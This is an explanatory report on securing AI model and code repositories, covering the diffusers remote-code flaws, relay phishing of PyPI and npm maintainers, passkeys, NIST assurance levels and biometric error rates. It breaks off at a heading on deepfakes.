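# Access control and identity verification for AI model and code repositories

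## What model and code repositories protect, and from whom

Access control for AI repositories determines who may download, upload or change the files that make up an AI model. A repository is a versioned store of these files, which include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the code that runs them, and the accompanying configuration and documentation. Identity verification establishes who is requesting access. Both apply whenever someone downloads a model from a public website, publishes a new one, or opens a company's internal copy of an unreleased model.

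### What is in a model repository

Hugging Face is the best-known model hub, a public website that hosts many parties' model repositories. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (jifengwu2k, 2026) lists what a language model's repository there typically contains: a description page, a configuration file, several tokenizer files, the weights, and sometimes a few custom Python files. The configuration file gives the model's dimensions, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary (Hugging Face, *Hub documentation*). The tokenizer turns text into the numbered units a model computes with. The weights of a large model are split across many numbered files in the safetensors format.

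None of this fully describes the computation, as jifengwu2k points out. A safetensors file holds named blocks of numbers, and the names are only conventions until code interprets them. That code is usually in a general library the user has already installed, but sometimes it comes with the model.

Files like these are stored in four kinds of places: model hubs, code hosts, package registries and private company stores. Code hosts such as GitHub hold source code, including the source of the libraries that load models. Package registries such as PyPI distribute those libraries so that users can install them with a single command. Companies use private stores for weights they have not released and, often, for vetted copies of other people's files. Running a single image model can involve three of the four. The user installs Hugging Face's diffusers library from PyPI, the maintainers keep its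 source on GitHub, and the library downloads the model from the hub. Anyone who can alter the files at any of those points can alter what runs on the user's machine.

Organisations treat these sources differently. In *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, Brandes (2026) observes that a firm that allows thousands of public packages may still deny a third-party automation script on GitHub access to its secrets, and that firms commonly restrict models pulled straight from a hub to experiments. Brandes's explanation is that firms are more cautious about outside files that can do more once inside. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher and compares cases rather than measuring a sample of firms, but the idea is useful and is discussed again below.

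### Download, upload, change

An attacker can download, upload or change files in a repository without permission, and each action does different damage. An unauthorised download exposes what the owner wanted to keep secret. An unauthorised upload deceives users by offering them a file under a name they take to be someone else's. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* links to the outlet's earlier report of a malicious Hugging Face repository whose name imitated OpenAI's. An unauthorised change corrupts something people already trust, and they may receive it without making a new decision, because their software fetches the latest version.

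Whether theft or tampering matters more depends on the model. If a developer has published the weights for everyone, nobody gains anything by stealing them, so the only security concern is uploads and changes. For an unreleased model, preventing unauthorized downloads is the first priority, but a company that trains and tests on its own internal copies also has reason to fear tampering.

The damage also differs in whether anyone can undo it. A stolen copy of weights is a set of files on someone else's disk. The owner can close the account that leaked them, replace every password and delete the original, and the copy will work as well as before, which is why Meta could not call back its LLaMA weights after they leaked in 2023. A bad change is more forgiving. Hugging Face keeps models as Git repositories, according to Hugging Face's *Repositories*, and Git is a system that records each successive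 version of a set of files, so a maintainer who notices the change can restore the version before it. (The company also sells storage without that history. There, recovery depends on somebody having made a backup.)

Restoring the repository does not fix machines that have already loaded the bad version because, as Brandes puts it, "revocation is not deletion". An organisation that has taken in a corrupted file needs to find every place it went, block further use, clear stored copies, rebuild whatever depended on it, and replace any passwords or keys the file could have read. If the file sent those keys to an attacker, the organisation faces the same problem as when a copy is stolen.

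### Why code and weights need the same protection

Repositories need to protect the small text files around a model's weights as well as the weights, as a group of flaws that became known in 2026 shows.

The diffusers library loads and runs models that generate images, video and audio. It reads a configuration file in the model's repository to determine which components to assemble. The library includes the code for most components, but some models need custom code, which is stored in the repository beside the weights. Running that code means running a stranger's program, so Hugging Face added a setting called trust_remote_code. Unless the user turns it on, the library is supposed to stop with an error and ask the user to inspect the custom code first.

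*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reports that a malicious repository could run arbitrary code on any computer that loaded it, without the user's approval. Every variant of the attack had the same root cause. The library used to load repositories checked for custom code at one stage and loaded the code at another, and the code it loaded could differ from what it had checked. *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026), which covers one of the flaws, rates it 8.8 out of 10 for severity and confirms that code ran even for users who had explicitly refused it.

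Zaban and Shani work for Zafran, which sells security products. They describe what the flaws made possible but do not report that anyone used them. The flaws are not in dispute, since Hugging Face fixed them. Zafran told Hugging Face about the first two on March 19, 2026, and says the corrected version, 0.38.0, came out on April 30; Infosecurity Magazine gives the date as May 1. At the library's rate of about 7 million downloads a month, people and automated systems downloaded it nearly ten million times between the report and the fix. It is unknown how many of those copies loaded a model from an untrusted source. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models, and Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged it.

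Anyone with permission to add one small file to a popular repository could therefore run programs on the computers of people who loaded it with an affected version of the library. Infosecurity Magazine reports Zafran's view that the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which came through the processing of datasets, had the same underlying weakness: software treated repository content as passive data when some of it could execute. An attacker can also change a model's answers by altering only the weights, which a reviewer who reads the code will not detect.

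### Authentication, authorisation, proofing and least privilege

The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes several checks that discussions of repository security often group under the word "identity".

Authentication checks that whoever makes a request controls the account or key they claim. In NIST's terms, the person proves possession and control of an authenticator (such as a password, phone or hardware key) that belongs to the account. Authorisation determines what that party may then do, such as read one repository, write to another and delete neither. Identity proofing links an account to a real person or organisation, usually through documents. A developer can pass any one of these checks and fail the others. For example, a pseudonymous developer may log in with a very secure key without having proved who they are, and an employee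 with a verified passport may not have permission to read a model's weights.

Least privilege is a rule about authorisation. It gives each party only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task lasts. Brandes traces the principle to the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder and extends it to files that come from outside. The proposal scores four things from 0 to 3: the authority A that a file will have, how firmly its identity is fixed (I), how well the organisation controls the route by which it enters (G), and how quickly the organisation could withdraw it (R). Direct use is defensible only when

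min(I, G, R) ≥ A.

Suppose a company wants its live service to run a model that requires custom code. This use scores 3 for authority, so identity must also score 3. If the company refers to the model by name alone, the contents can change without review, so identity scores 1 and the test fails regardless of the other scores. Pinning an exact version raises identity to 2, and reaching 3 requires a further measure, such as a signature or an enforced policy. Alternatively, the company can keep its existing checks and reduce the authority by running the model in an isolated test environment with no sensitive credentials, where a score of 1 on each of the others is enough. Under this scoring, limiting what a file can do can help as much as learning more about where it came from. Brandes concedes that the scores are rough ranks, and nobody has yet tested whether separate assessors would assign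 the same ones.

### NIST's assurance levels

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) sets separate scales for the strength of identity proofing and authentication. An identity assurance level (IAL) describes how thoroughly a person's identity was checked. An authentication assurance level (AAL) describes how hard it is for anyone else to log in as that person. The guidelines are mainly for US federal agencies, but private organisations may adopt them.

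| Level | Identity proofing (IAL) | Authentication (AAL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks basic personal details against credible sources and takes steps to link them to the applicant | Accepts a single factor, such as a password |
| 2 | Demands more evidence and a stricter check that it belongs to the applicant | Demands two different factors and offers a phishing-resistant option |
| 3 | Adds an on-site session with a trained agent and at least one biometric | Demands phishing resistance and a private key that nobody can export from its device |

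A factor is something the user knows, has or is. Phishing lures the user to a counterfeit login page. With a phishing-resistant method, the attacker gets nothing reusable even if the user tries to log in there.

The scales address different failures. When proofing fails, an impostor obtains an account in someone else's name, whereas an authentication failure lets an attacker take over an account that someone else rightfully holds. An organisation first assesses the harm an intruder could do through each group of users. Low, moderate and high harm correspond to initial levels of 1, 2 and 3, which the organisation then adjusts. The final levels can differ between scales. For example, NIST describes a low-impact service that needs AAL2 alongside IAL1 because it exposes personal information. NIST also allows for services that need no proofing. According to NIST's *Change Log*, the previous revision,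 published in 2017, split the scales partly to allow strong authentication of people who stay pseudonymous.

NIST rates the strength of a login separately from the proof of a user's identity, which suits open-source development, where many contributors have never given a legal name. Under this scheme, a hub could require an AAL3 login from the maintainer of a heavily used model without ever asking for a passport. But NIST's descriptions of level 3 on both scales include people with privileged or administrator access whose compromise could cause a major incident. An engineer who administers an AI company's store of unreleased weights fits those descriptions well.

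Proofing also creates risks, which the guidelines require organisations to weigh. Legitimate people get stuck in the process and give up, and whoever keeps the documents may later lose them in a breach. NIST's *Introduction* states that the guidelines do not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication or access to programming interfaces on a user's behalf. This is a larger problem for repositories, because much of their traffic is between programs.

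### One model file, from developer to user

These checks happen at different stages of a file's history, and a good result at one stage is little evidence of a good result at the next.

1. Training ends, and a developer saves the weights in her company's private store. Which colleagues, and which automated jobs, may read the file or overwrite it?
2. She opens an account on a model hub. Is she the person she claims to be, and does she work for the company she names? This is the proofing question, and the hub may reasonably decide not to ask it.
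3. She uploads the model. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* shows a common way to do so: a short command sends the weights and tokenizer to a personal or organisational namespace (the part of the address that names the owner), using an access token, a secret string that lets a program act for an account. The hub now faces a program. Does the token belong to a valid account, and may that account publish in the organisation's name?
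4. A user comes across the page. Does the name on it really belong to the organisation he has in mind? The developer's careful login is no help to him if he has landed on an imitation.
5. He asks for the file. For an open model, who he is hardly matters. For a restricted one, somebody has to decide whether he qualifies, and on what evidence.
6. His software loads the model. Are these the same bytes the developer uploaded, and has he agreed to run whatever code came with them?
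7. Months later a new version appears. Is the party behind it still the developer from step 2? She may have left the company, handed the project to a stranger, or lost her password.

### Four attackers

A stronger login helps against a thief who takes over a real account with stolen credentials, but not against an impostor who holds his own account under a false identity. An insider passes both the login and the identity check legitimately, so the remaining defenses are least privilege and the attention of colleagues. A state can use any of these methods, or several at once, and has more money and patience than the other attackers.

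| Attacker | Unauthorised download | Unauthorised upload | Unauthorised change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor | Poses as a qualified researcher to obtain restricted weights | Publishes a model under a lookalike name | Must first persuade a maintainer to grant write access |
| Thief of credentials | Copies everything the victim's account can read | Publishes under the victim's real name | Replaces files that users already trust |
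| Insider | Copies unreleased weights through valid permissions | Publishes files that colleagues have not reviewed | Alters weights or code, knowing what reviewers tend to miss |
| State | Recruits staff or breaks into the private store | Maintains false developer accounts for years | Plants a lasting flaw in a widely used library or model |

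## Logging in with passwords, security keys and passkeys

An attacker who wants to publish under a maintainer's name must log in as that maintainer or steal something that bypasses the login. How hard it is to log in depends on what the site requires. A password proves only that the person entering it knows it. Because users send their passwords to the site, a counterfeit site that receives one can use it to log in as the user.

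Many sites therefore ask for a second factor too (two-factor authentication, or 2FA), often a six-digit code from an app on the user's phone. The usual name for this is a time-based one-time password, or TOTP. Verdaccio's *Two factor authentication*, a manual page for software that runs private package registries, gives the principle: the registry and the app share one random secret, and both derive the same code from it and the current time. With K for the secret and t for the time in seconds, the standard calculation is

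code = Truncate(HMAC(K, ⌊t / 30⌋)) mod 1,000,000.

HMAC is a function that mixes the secret, K, with the number of the current half-minute so that nobody can work out K from the result. Truncation shortens the result to a code that a person can type. A correct code shows that somebody had access to K within the last minute or so, but not which website the user typed it into.

In a public-key login, the user's device proves that it holds a private key without sending any secret to the site. The device signs a new value generated by the site, and the site checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. A security key is a small piece of hardware that holds private keys. A passkey does the same job from a phone or laptop, or from several devices that share a copy, and can replace the password. Both use the WebAuthn browser standard.

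### How a phishing site relays a one-time code

In July 2025, PyPI users received emails asking them to verify their addresses. The link led to pypj.org instead of pypi.org. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2025), the attackers' server passed each request on to the real PyPI and sent back the response, so users saw genuine pages rather than a copy of the site.

Attackers can get past a one-time code by placing a server between the user and PyPI. The user types a name and password, and the server forwards them to PyPI. When PyPI asks for the code, the user types it and the server forwards it while it is still valid. PyPI then sends back a session cookie, a string that keeps a browser logged in, which also passes through the attackers' server.

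The attackers phished four accounts and used one to upload two releases of the num2words package that contained malware. The owner removed the releases within hours. The domain registrar disabled the fake site about 47 hours after a user warned PyPI about it on a Saturday afternoon. Some of the least protected accounts, those of long-inactive users who had never set up a second factor, were safer than average because these users would have had to confirm their email address before going further, and the confirmation email links to the real site.

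### A passkey login, step by step

The following steps use PyPI as the example, where the key comes after a password. GitHub also accepts a passkey instead of the password.

1. The maintainer, already logged in, chooses to add a key. PyPI sends her browser a random number and the domain the key is for, pypi.org.
2. The browser checks that the page really comes from that domain. Her device then creates a new key pair for pypi.org alone, keeps the private key and returns the public one.
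3. PyPI stores the public key with her account. Anyone who later copies PyPI's database gets nothing that would let them log in.
4. At her next login, PyPI sends a fresh random number, the challenge.
5. The browser writes a short record containing the challenge and the address of the page she is on. The browser fills in the address itself, and the page has no way to change it.
6. The device looks for a key that belongs to the domain, waits for her to approve (with a touch, a PIN, or a fingerprint or face scan) and signs.
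7. PyPI checks the signature with her public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it has just issued and that the address in the record is its own.

In outline, the signature in step 6 is

s = Sign(private key, H(domain) ‖ device data ‖ H(record)),

where H is a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, and ‖ means that one item follows another. The device data include whether the user approved. Because the challenge is new each time, a signature that somebody recorded last week will not work today.

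A pypi.org key protects the victim even if she doesn't notice that she is on pypj.org. The fake site can fetch a real challenge from PyPI and pass it to her browser, but if it requests a signature from her pypi.org key, the browser blocks the request because the page comes from another domain. If it requests a signature from a pypj.org key, her device has none. Even if she mistakenly created one there, PyPI would reject the signature because it has never seen that public key and because the signed record contains the pypj.org address. If the attackers corrected the address, the signature would no longer match the record.

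EuroPython's *Anatomy of a Phishing Campaign* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk on the PyPI case, claims that WebAuthn "stopped the attack cold". WebAuthn's design makes this claim credible, but PyPI's report does not include the number of people with security keys who clicked the link, so nobody can calculate its success rate.

A user with a security key can still be phished if the site also accepts one-time codes from them, because a fake page can display a message that the key is not working and ask for a code instead. The same risk applies to a maintainer who adds a passkey but keeps an authenticator app as a backup.

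### The phishing of an npm maintainer, September 2025

npm, which GitHub owns, is the main registry for JavaScript packages. Josh Junon, known there as Qix, helped to maintain several small utilities on which a large part of the world's web software depends. On September 8, 2025, an email reached him from an address at npmjs.help. fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised* reproduces the text. It told him that he had not updated his two-factor credentials for more than 12 months and that npm would start locking outdated accounts on September 10. Someone had registered the domain three days earlier.

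Junon used one-time codes. He entered his username, password and code on the fake page, and according to The Hacker News (2025), the attackers probably relayed them as the PyPI attackers had done. From about 13:00 UTC, the attackers published altered versions of his packages. Eriksen's *We Got Lucky* counts 18, including the widely used debug and chalk, while The Hacker News lists 20. Together the packages had around 2.6 billion downloads a week.

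Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, saw the alerts and wrote to Junon roughly an hour after the first bad release. The Stack reports that detection took less than two hours. Removing the files from the registry took longer. At 17:11 UTC, npm still showed malicious code in one of the packages, and Junon did not report that npm had contacted him until some minutes later. He could do little himself because the attackers had reset his second factor and the password reset did not work. He was locked out for nearly 12 hours. A colleague who shared publishing rights on some of the packages could release clean versions to supersede the bad ones, but Junon understood that the colleague could not withdraw the bad ones either.

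The malware redirected cryptocurrency payments to the attackers. OSV's *GHSA-4x49-vf9v-38px* (2025), the advisory on debug, explains that the malware worked only in web browsers and did not affect servers or command-line programs. The attackers made less than $1,000, according to The Stack. Eriksen cites the security firm JFrog's estimate of about 2.6 million downloads of the malicious versions and attributes the small loss to luck. I think he is right as far as the login is concerned, because the same access would have let the attackers ship code that copied passwords and cloud keys from every machine that installed it.

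### What the sites require now

Six days after Junon's account was compromised, GitHub learned of a self-spreading worm on npm, and it soon announced a plan to tighten the registry's rules. As part of this plan, GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) ended new setups of time-based one-time codes (TOTP) from early October 2025 and promised to phase out existing ones in favour of security keys and passkeys.

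| Site | Second factors | Who must have one |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Passkeys, security keys, authenticator apps, GitHub's mobile app, text messages | Groups of code contributors that GitHub selects, since March 2023 |
| npm | Passkeys and security keys; one-time codes for users who already had them | Anyone who publishes, except with a token that bypasses the check; maintainers of leading packages, in stages since February 2022 |
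| PyPI | Passkeys, security keys, one-time codes | Every account, since January 1, 2024 |

The exception for npm tokens that bypass two-factor authentication is shrinking. Since July 2026, these tokens have been unable to change an account's settings or a package's maintainers, and GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) sets January 2027 as the target for ending direct publishing with them.

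*Two factor authentication across package registries* (2026) compares 25 registries as of August 2026 and finds that only two, PyPI and Microsoft's NuGet, require two-factor authentication for all users. Docker Hub, where developers publish ready-to-run software images, offers optional one-time codes. The comparison does not cover model hubs such as Hugging Face, but their users still depend on the security of PyPI and GitHub logins because the libraries that load their models come through those sites.

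GitHub has published the most complete figures on the effects of requiring two-factor authentication (2FA). *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 had enrolled, and that 2FA use among all active contributors had risen by 54%. Users had registered nearly 1.4 million passkeys since the test release in July 2023. Support requests about 2FA fell by a third. GitHub attributes the drop to its design work, including a check 28 days after setup that helped a quarter of users fix a mistake or replace a lost factor.

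These figures cover enrolment and support. GitHub gives no count of stolen accounts before and after the requirement, so its effect on attacks remains unmeasured. The enrolment figures also don't distinguish stronger second factors from weaker ones. Someone who receives codes by text message counts as enrolled, and an attacker can relay those codes as easily as codes from an app. Andrew Shikiar, executive director of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys, conceded the weakness of text messages when GitHub's requirement began but thought it better to keep them than to remove them. His view is reasonable for people without a smartphone or a modern computer. The share of text messages among second factors at GitHub fell by almost 25% in the year to early 2024.

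In 2022, a giveaway paid for by Google offered 4,000 hardware keys to maintainers of the top 1% of PyPI projects. PyPI (2025) reports that at the end of 2025, just over 52% of its active users had a second factor that resists phishing. Nearly half therefore still had nothing better than one-time codes, two years after 2FA became compulsory. When someone logs in with a one-time code from an unfamiliar device, PyPI now also requires them to click a link in an email (*New Login Verification for TOTP-based Logins*, 2025), so an attacker can no longer get in with a relayed code alone.

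### Ways around a strong login

People lose phones and security keys, so every site needs a way to let them back in without these devices. An attacker who can pass as a locked-out user can get in the same way. PyPI faced this risk with each of the 2,221 account recovery requests it resolved in 2025, about six a day.

npm gives users a set of single-use recovery codes when they turn on 2FA. If a user loses those too, npm's *Recovering your 2FA-enabled account* describes a form that asks for a code sent to the registered email address. Users who no longer have that address can skip this step and go straight to a support ticket, where staff have to judge the case on whatever evidence the person supplies. A GitHub account that the user linked beforehand can help to settle it, which makes the security of the npm account depend partly on the GitHub one.

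Email is an unsafe way to recover an account when the address belongs to a domain whose registration has expired. An attacker can buy the domain, receive the mail and request a password reset. PyPI now checks for expired domains to prevent this. Old accounts without a second factor were little affected by the July phishing, but they seem more vulnerable than other accounts to this attack because the confirmation email that would have protected them would go to the domain's new owner.

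In June 2026, GitHub began blocking high-impact npm accounts from making changes to packages for 72 hours after an email address change or the use of a recovery code. GitHub says this gives the real owner time to object. The delay is a sensible defence against a thief who gets in through account recovery, but it might not have protected Junon. His attackers logged in with a valid code, and he believes they did not change his email address.

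A passkey protects only the login itself. After that, the browser sends a session cookie with each request, and a thief who copies the cookie may be able to continue the session from another machine without logging in. The thief may then try to register a new passkey to regain access after the session ends. Sites can limit this by asking for the existing key again before any such change. In 2024 GitHub was also investigating ways to tie a session to one device, so that a copied cookie would not work elsewhere.

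Malicious software on a developer's computer looks for cookies and access tokens. In August 2025, attackers altered Nx, a popular set of build tools. Eriksen says their version collected tokens from developers' machines and posted them publicly on GitHub, after which the attackers used them to make private repositories public. A company that keeps unreleased model code in such a repository cannot undo the leak. The Hacker News describes another campaign in which attackers took over GitHub accounts with stolen tokens or with credentials from the logs of infostealers, programs that scrape saved logins from infected computers. A more recent attack may have reached GitHub itself. Kurmi (2026), in *5 Supply Chain Attacks in 48 Hours*, attributes a May 2026 breach of the company to a poisoned code editor extension, though Kurmi writes for StepSecurity, which sells protection against such attacks.

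A hardware key limits the harm malware can do on an infected computer, because the malware cannot copy the private key off the device. The malware can still use a session the owner has opened, or wait until the owner expects to touch the key and then send its own request.

### Device-bound or synced keys

Some passkeys never leave the device that created them. Password managers such as Apple's and Google's copy others between the user's devices through a cloud account. Both kinds produce the same sort of signature and protect against lookalike sites such as pypj.org in the same way.

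Synced passkeys differ from device-bound ones in who else might get hold of the key. Password managers encrypt synced passkeys, so a thief needs more than a copy of the stored data. But someone who takes over the cloud account and passes its checks for adding a new device may obtain every passkey in it. The login to a model repository is then only as strong as an unrelated company's account recovery process. Synced passkeys also fall short of NIST's AAL3 because they can leave the device.

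But a maintainer can lose a hardware key. If she loses her phone, she gets her synced passkeys back when she signs in on a new one. If her only key was a hardware key, she has to go through the site's recovery process. If that fails and the project has no other maintainer, nobody can publish a security fix. Junon's 12 hours without access to his own account give some idea of the disruption, and he had colleagues on some of his packages.

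The standard safeguard against losing a hardware key is to register two and keep one somewhere else. This works for people who can afford the second key and remember to enrol it on each site. Recovery codes are cheaper, but they can undo the protection the hardware provides. npm's *Configuring two-factor authentication* recommends storing them in a password manager. If that manager syncs through the cloud, anyone who breaks into it can use the codes in place of the hardware key. The maintainer then has the inconvenience of a device-bound key with much the same exposure as a synced one. Keeping the codes on paper in a locked drawer avoids this problem.

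For most lone maintainers, the synced passkey looks like the better choice. The attackers in both 2025 phishing cases relayed codes, and neither case involved a stolen cloud account. Any passkey would have prevented the relay as long as no weaker factor remained on the account. Someone who maintains a library that millions of people install has more reason to buy the two hardware keys. An engineer who administers a company's unreleased weights has the strongest reason, and losing a key is least of a problem for her because a colleague who knows her can confirm her identity and enrol a replacement the same day.

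## Fingerprints, faces and identity documents

Biometrics is the automated recognition of people by their physical or behavioural traits. Examples include a maintainer approving a passkey login with her fingerprint, a user sending a company pictures of his passport and face, and an engineer touching a reader to open a server room. Each system compares new scans with a biometric template, a numerical description of the person's face, fingerprint or iris. The main privacy difference between these systems is who holds the template.

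| Use | What the system compares | Where the template is | Who can lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a key on the user's own device | A new scan with the few templates on that device | In protected storage on the phone, laptop or security key | The user, if a thief takes the device and gets past its protection |
| Matching a selfie to an identity document | A new picture of the face with the portrait on the document | On a company's server or its supplier's, often beside images of the document | The company, the supplier, or a contractor with access to the files |
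| Entering a room | A new scan with one employee's template, or with everyone's | In the entry system's database, or on a card the employee carries | The employer or the firm that runs the system; the employee, if it is on the card |

When a fingerprint unlocks a passkey, the device checks the fingerprint and the website never receives it. NIST recommends that systems compare biometrics on the user's device, because a central store lets an attacker target more people at once, while taking templates from phones requires stealing the phones.

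### How a system decides that two scans match

The first capture is called enrolment. In face recognition, the software finds the face in the picture, aligns it and passes it to a neural network, which turns it into a list of numbers called the template. At the next attempt, the software makes a second list from the new picture and calculates a score, s, for how similar the two lists are. The system accepts the person if s reaches a threshold, T.

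Two pictures of the same person almost never produce identical lists, because light, angle and age all change them. Some strangers also produce similar lists by chance. Any threshold therefore leads to two kinds of error:

false match rate, FMR(T) = share of comparisons between different people where s ≥ T

false non-match rate, FNMR(T) = share of comparisons of a person with herself where s < T

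In a hypothetical test, an employer tries a door reader on 100,000 pairs of scans from different people and 1,000 pairs in which both scans are from the same person. At a threshold of 70, ten of the different-person pairs match and 20 of the same-person pairs don't, so the false match rate is 1 in 10,000 and the false non-match rate is 2%. Raising the threshold to 80 reduces the false matches to one but increases the false non-matches to 60. A stranger is then a tenth as likely to get in by chance, but the reader rejects staff three times as often. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect.

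In *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests of the technology, Grother (2026) treats the match threshold as a policy decision for the system's owner. Better algorithms make that decision easier. Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2014 algorithm scored them so low that a threshold loose enough to match them would also have matched 48% of pairs of strangers. Two algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them at a score that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach.

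### Five tries or ten thousand templates

For logins, NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. The previous limit for false matches was 1 in 1,000, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. NIST also requires users to wait at least 30 seconds before each new try after five failed attempts in a row, or ten if the system can detect fakes such as printed photographs. After 50 failures, or 100 with fake detection, the system must turn biometrics off and offer another method if the user has one.

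Suppose a thief picks up a maintainer's phone and tries to open it with his own fingers. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in N of them is

P = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

If a fingerprint reader has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and allows five tries, a thief has about a 0.05% chance, or 1 in 2,000, of getting in. With 100 tries, the chance is about 1%. Real tries are not fully independent, because a finger that has failed once will probably fail again, so the thief has a better chance with a different finger.

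False matches are more likely when a system searches a whole database. A door that identifies people by face alone has to compare each visitor with every employee. If the company has 10,000 templates and the system has the same error rate per comparison as the phone, one scan of a stranger produces at least one false match about 63% of the time, because the system makes 10,000 comparisons instead of five. With 500 employees, the rate is still nearly 5%.

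To cut an intruder's chance of matching any of 10,000 templates to 1%, the owner needs a false match rate of about 1 in a million. Grother notes that Apple claims roughly this rate for Face ID, its face lock for phones. But with any given algorithm, a stricter threshold shuts out more staff. Adding a badge reduces the risk without this drawback. The system reads the employee's number from the badge and makes a single comparison, so an intruder needs both the badge and a face that happens to match that employee's.

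The formula is a rough guide to real searches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of its face recognition tests, explains that some search algorithms do not make a series of separate comparisons, so only direct tests can establish their error rates.

False match rates are also of little use for predicting whether a determined attacker will succeed, because testers measure them with people who make no effort to look like the victim. NIST points out that biometric traits are not secrets. Anyone can photograph a face, people leave fingerprints on what they touch, and a good camera can capture an iris. NIST therefore accepts a biometric for login only together with a physical authenticator, such as the phone that holds the key, and requires a non-biometric alternative for every user. It also prohibits voice matching.

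### Error rates for different groups

An average false match rate can hide large differences between groups. Grother gives figures for one commercial algorithm that compared men aged 20 to 35 at a single threshold. Two men born in Poland falsely matched about once in 24,000 comparisons, two born in Ghana about once in 1,550, and two born in Vietnam about once in 1,600. A man born in Poland and one born in Ghana falsely matched at most about once in a million. A test that pairs people at random from around the world will therefore greatly understate the risk from an intruder who resembles the victim.

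In a database search, the gap can decide whether the system is usable. If all 10,000 templates belonged to men of the same age and birthplace as an unenrolled man seeking access, the formula would give a false match in about 34% of searches at the Polish rate and more than 99% at the Ghanaian rate. Grother reports a similar pattern in measured searches, where a threshold that nominally allows one false alarm in 500 searches produced one in 16 for East Asian women and about one in 1,300 for East European men.

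According to NIST, false matches come mainly from real similarity between faces and occur even in excellent photographs. An algorithm may also be bad at telling members of a group apart because its developers trained it on too few of their faces. False non-matches have more to do with how the photograph is taken. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height catches very tall or very short people at an angle. A company can fix its lighting but would have to replace a purchased algorithm to correct its errors.

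A false non-match inconveniences the user, who notices it, but a higher false match rate makes someone's account easier to break into, and the victim has no way of knowing. NIST requires systems to meet the false match limit of 1 in 10,000 for all demographic groups, including by sex and skin tone where these affect performance. NIST considers it infeasible to set a separate threshold for each group, so an owner whose system exceeds the limit for one group has to raise the threshold for everyone or buy a better algorithm.

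Apple warns that false matches on Face ID are more likely for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. According to Grother, identical twins make up about 0.7% of the US population. The risk is small for most maintainers, but someone with an identical twin would do better to use a PIN.

Face recognition can still be a reasonable way to unlock a phone. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, modern systems can be highly accurate when the user cooperates and the conditions are controlled, although the technology makes more errors for some groups, including Black people, women, East Asians and older people. An attacker must also have the phone first, a protection that a server lacks.

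### Checking a document over the internet

Some organisations want identity proofing as well as a strong login, and some model providers ask for an identity document before they grant access. Biometric Update's *Dispel launches biometric identity proofing for OT remote access* describes such a check for people who log in remotely to industrial machinery. The same check could work equally well for a contractor who needs access to a private model store.

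1. The applicant photographs an identity document with a phone. The software reads the details and looks for a real person who fits them.
2. Document validation checks whether the document is genuine.
3. The applicant takes a selfie or a short video. A liveness test checks that a living person is in front of the camera rather than a photograph, a screen or a mask.
4. Face matching compares the selfie with the portrait on the document.
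5. The system links the verified person to an account. With Dispel's product, this can be an account that several of a supplier's employees share, so the operator can tell which of them is using it.

The customer decides when to require the check, for example only for the most sensitive equipment. Dispel says its process meets NIST's identity assurance level 2, through an accredited provider.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested the main steps separately in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the tests used live volunteers and ordinary phones, which makes them more realistic than tests on stored images. DHS set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure.

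| Step | Systems tested | Systems that met the minimum for security |
|---|---|---|
| Document validation | 7 | 2 |
| Liveness, active (the user has to do something) | 6 | 3 |
| Liveness, passive (the software only analyses the image) | 12 | 1 |
| Face match against impostors of similar demographics | 16 | 7 |

Document validation performed worst. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, the testers used genuine documents from Maryland and California and fraudulent ones from a DHS laboratory. One of the two systems that met the security threshold accepted just under 5.7% of the fraudulent documents. The system that rejected the fewest genuine documents, 0.6%, accepted 13.8% of the fraudulent ones. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fraudulent ones. Only one system did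 well at both accepting genuine documents and rejecting fraudulent ones.

The liveness results in Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* show the same trade-off as a matching threshold. One active system stopped every attack but turned away about 6% of real users, just over the 5% that DHS allowed. The best passive system, Paravision's, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of real users, in 2.3 seconds. An active system from Idemia Public Security took 23 seconds and did somewhat worse on both error rates. The other 11 passive systems all missed the security threshold, so Paravision's claim that passive tests have caught up is true only of its own product.

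Face matching was the strongest step. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of the 16 systems met all the minimum thresholds, but three systems failed to match more than half of genuine users. On the median system, impostors from the same demographic group as the victim succeeded 11 times as often as impostors in general. Shufti, one of the better performers, says its system made 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of similar people, or 1 in 5,000.

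These steps stop different attackers. Someone with a stolen passport must get past the liveness test and the face match, because the portrait is of somebody else. An attacker whose forged passport carries his own photograph passes both, because he is a live person who matches the portrait. Only document validation can catch him, and it was the weakest step in the DHS tests. Many modern passports contain a chip with a portrait that the issuing country has digitally signed, and a service that reads the chip depends much less on judging a photograph of a plastic page.

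Even a perfect identity check would not show a hub whether a publisher works for the company she names, because a passport does not list her employer.

### Deepfakes and injected video

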